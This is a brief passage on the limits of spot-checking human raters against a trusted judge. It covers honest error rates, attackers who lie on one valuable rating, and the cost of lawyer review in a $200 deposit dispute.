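Honest mistakes also limit spot checks. Suppose an honest rater disagrees with the trusted judge 10 per cent of the time. If the system checks 31 per cent of ratings and closes an account after one disagreement, the honest rater's account lasts about 32 ratings on average. The system could wait for several failures before closing an account, but then an attacker who had rated honestly until that point could lie on the one rating that was valuable to it and keep the account.

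The operator can check more often where a lie would be worth more. But in a dispute over a $200 deposit, if a lawyer charged $50 to review an answer, checking 24 per cent of answers would add an average of $12 to the cost of each question. If most of the raters were new accounts, it would add nearly $50.
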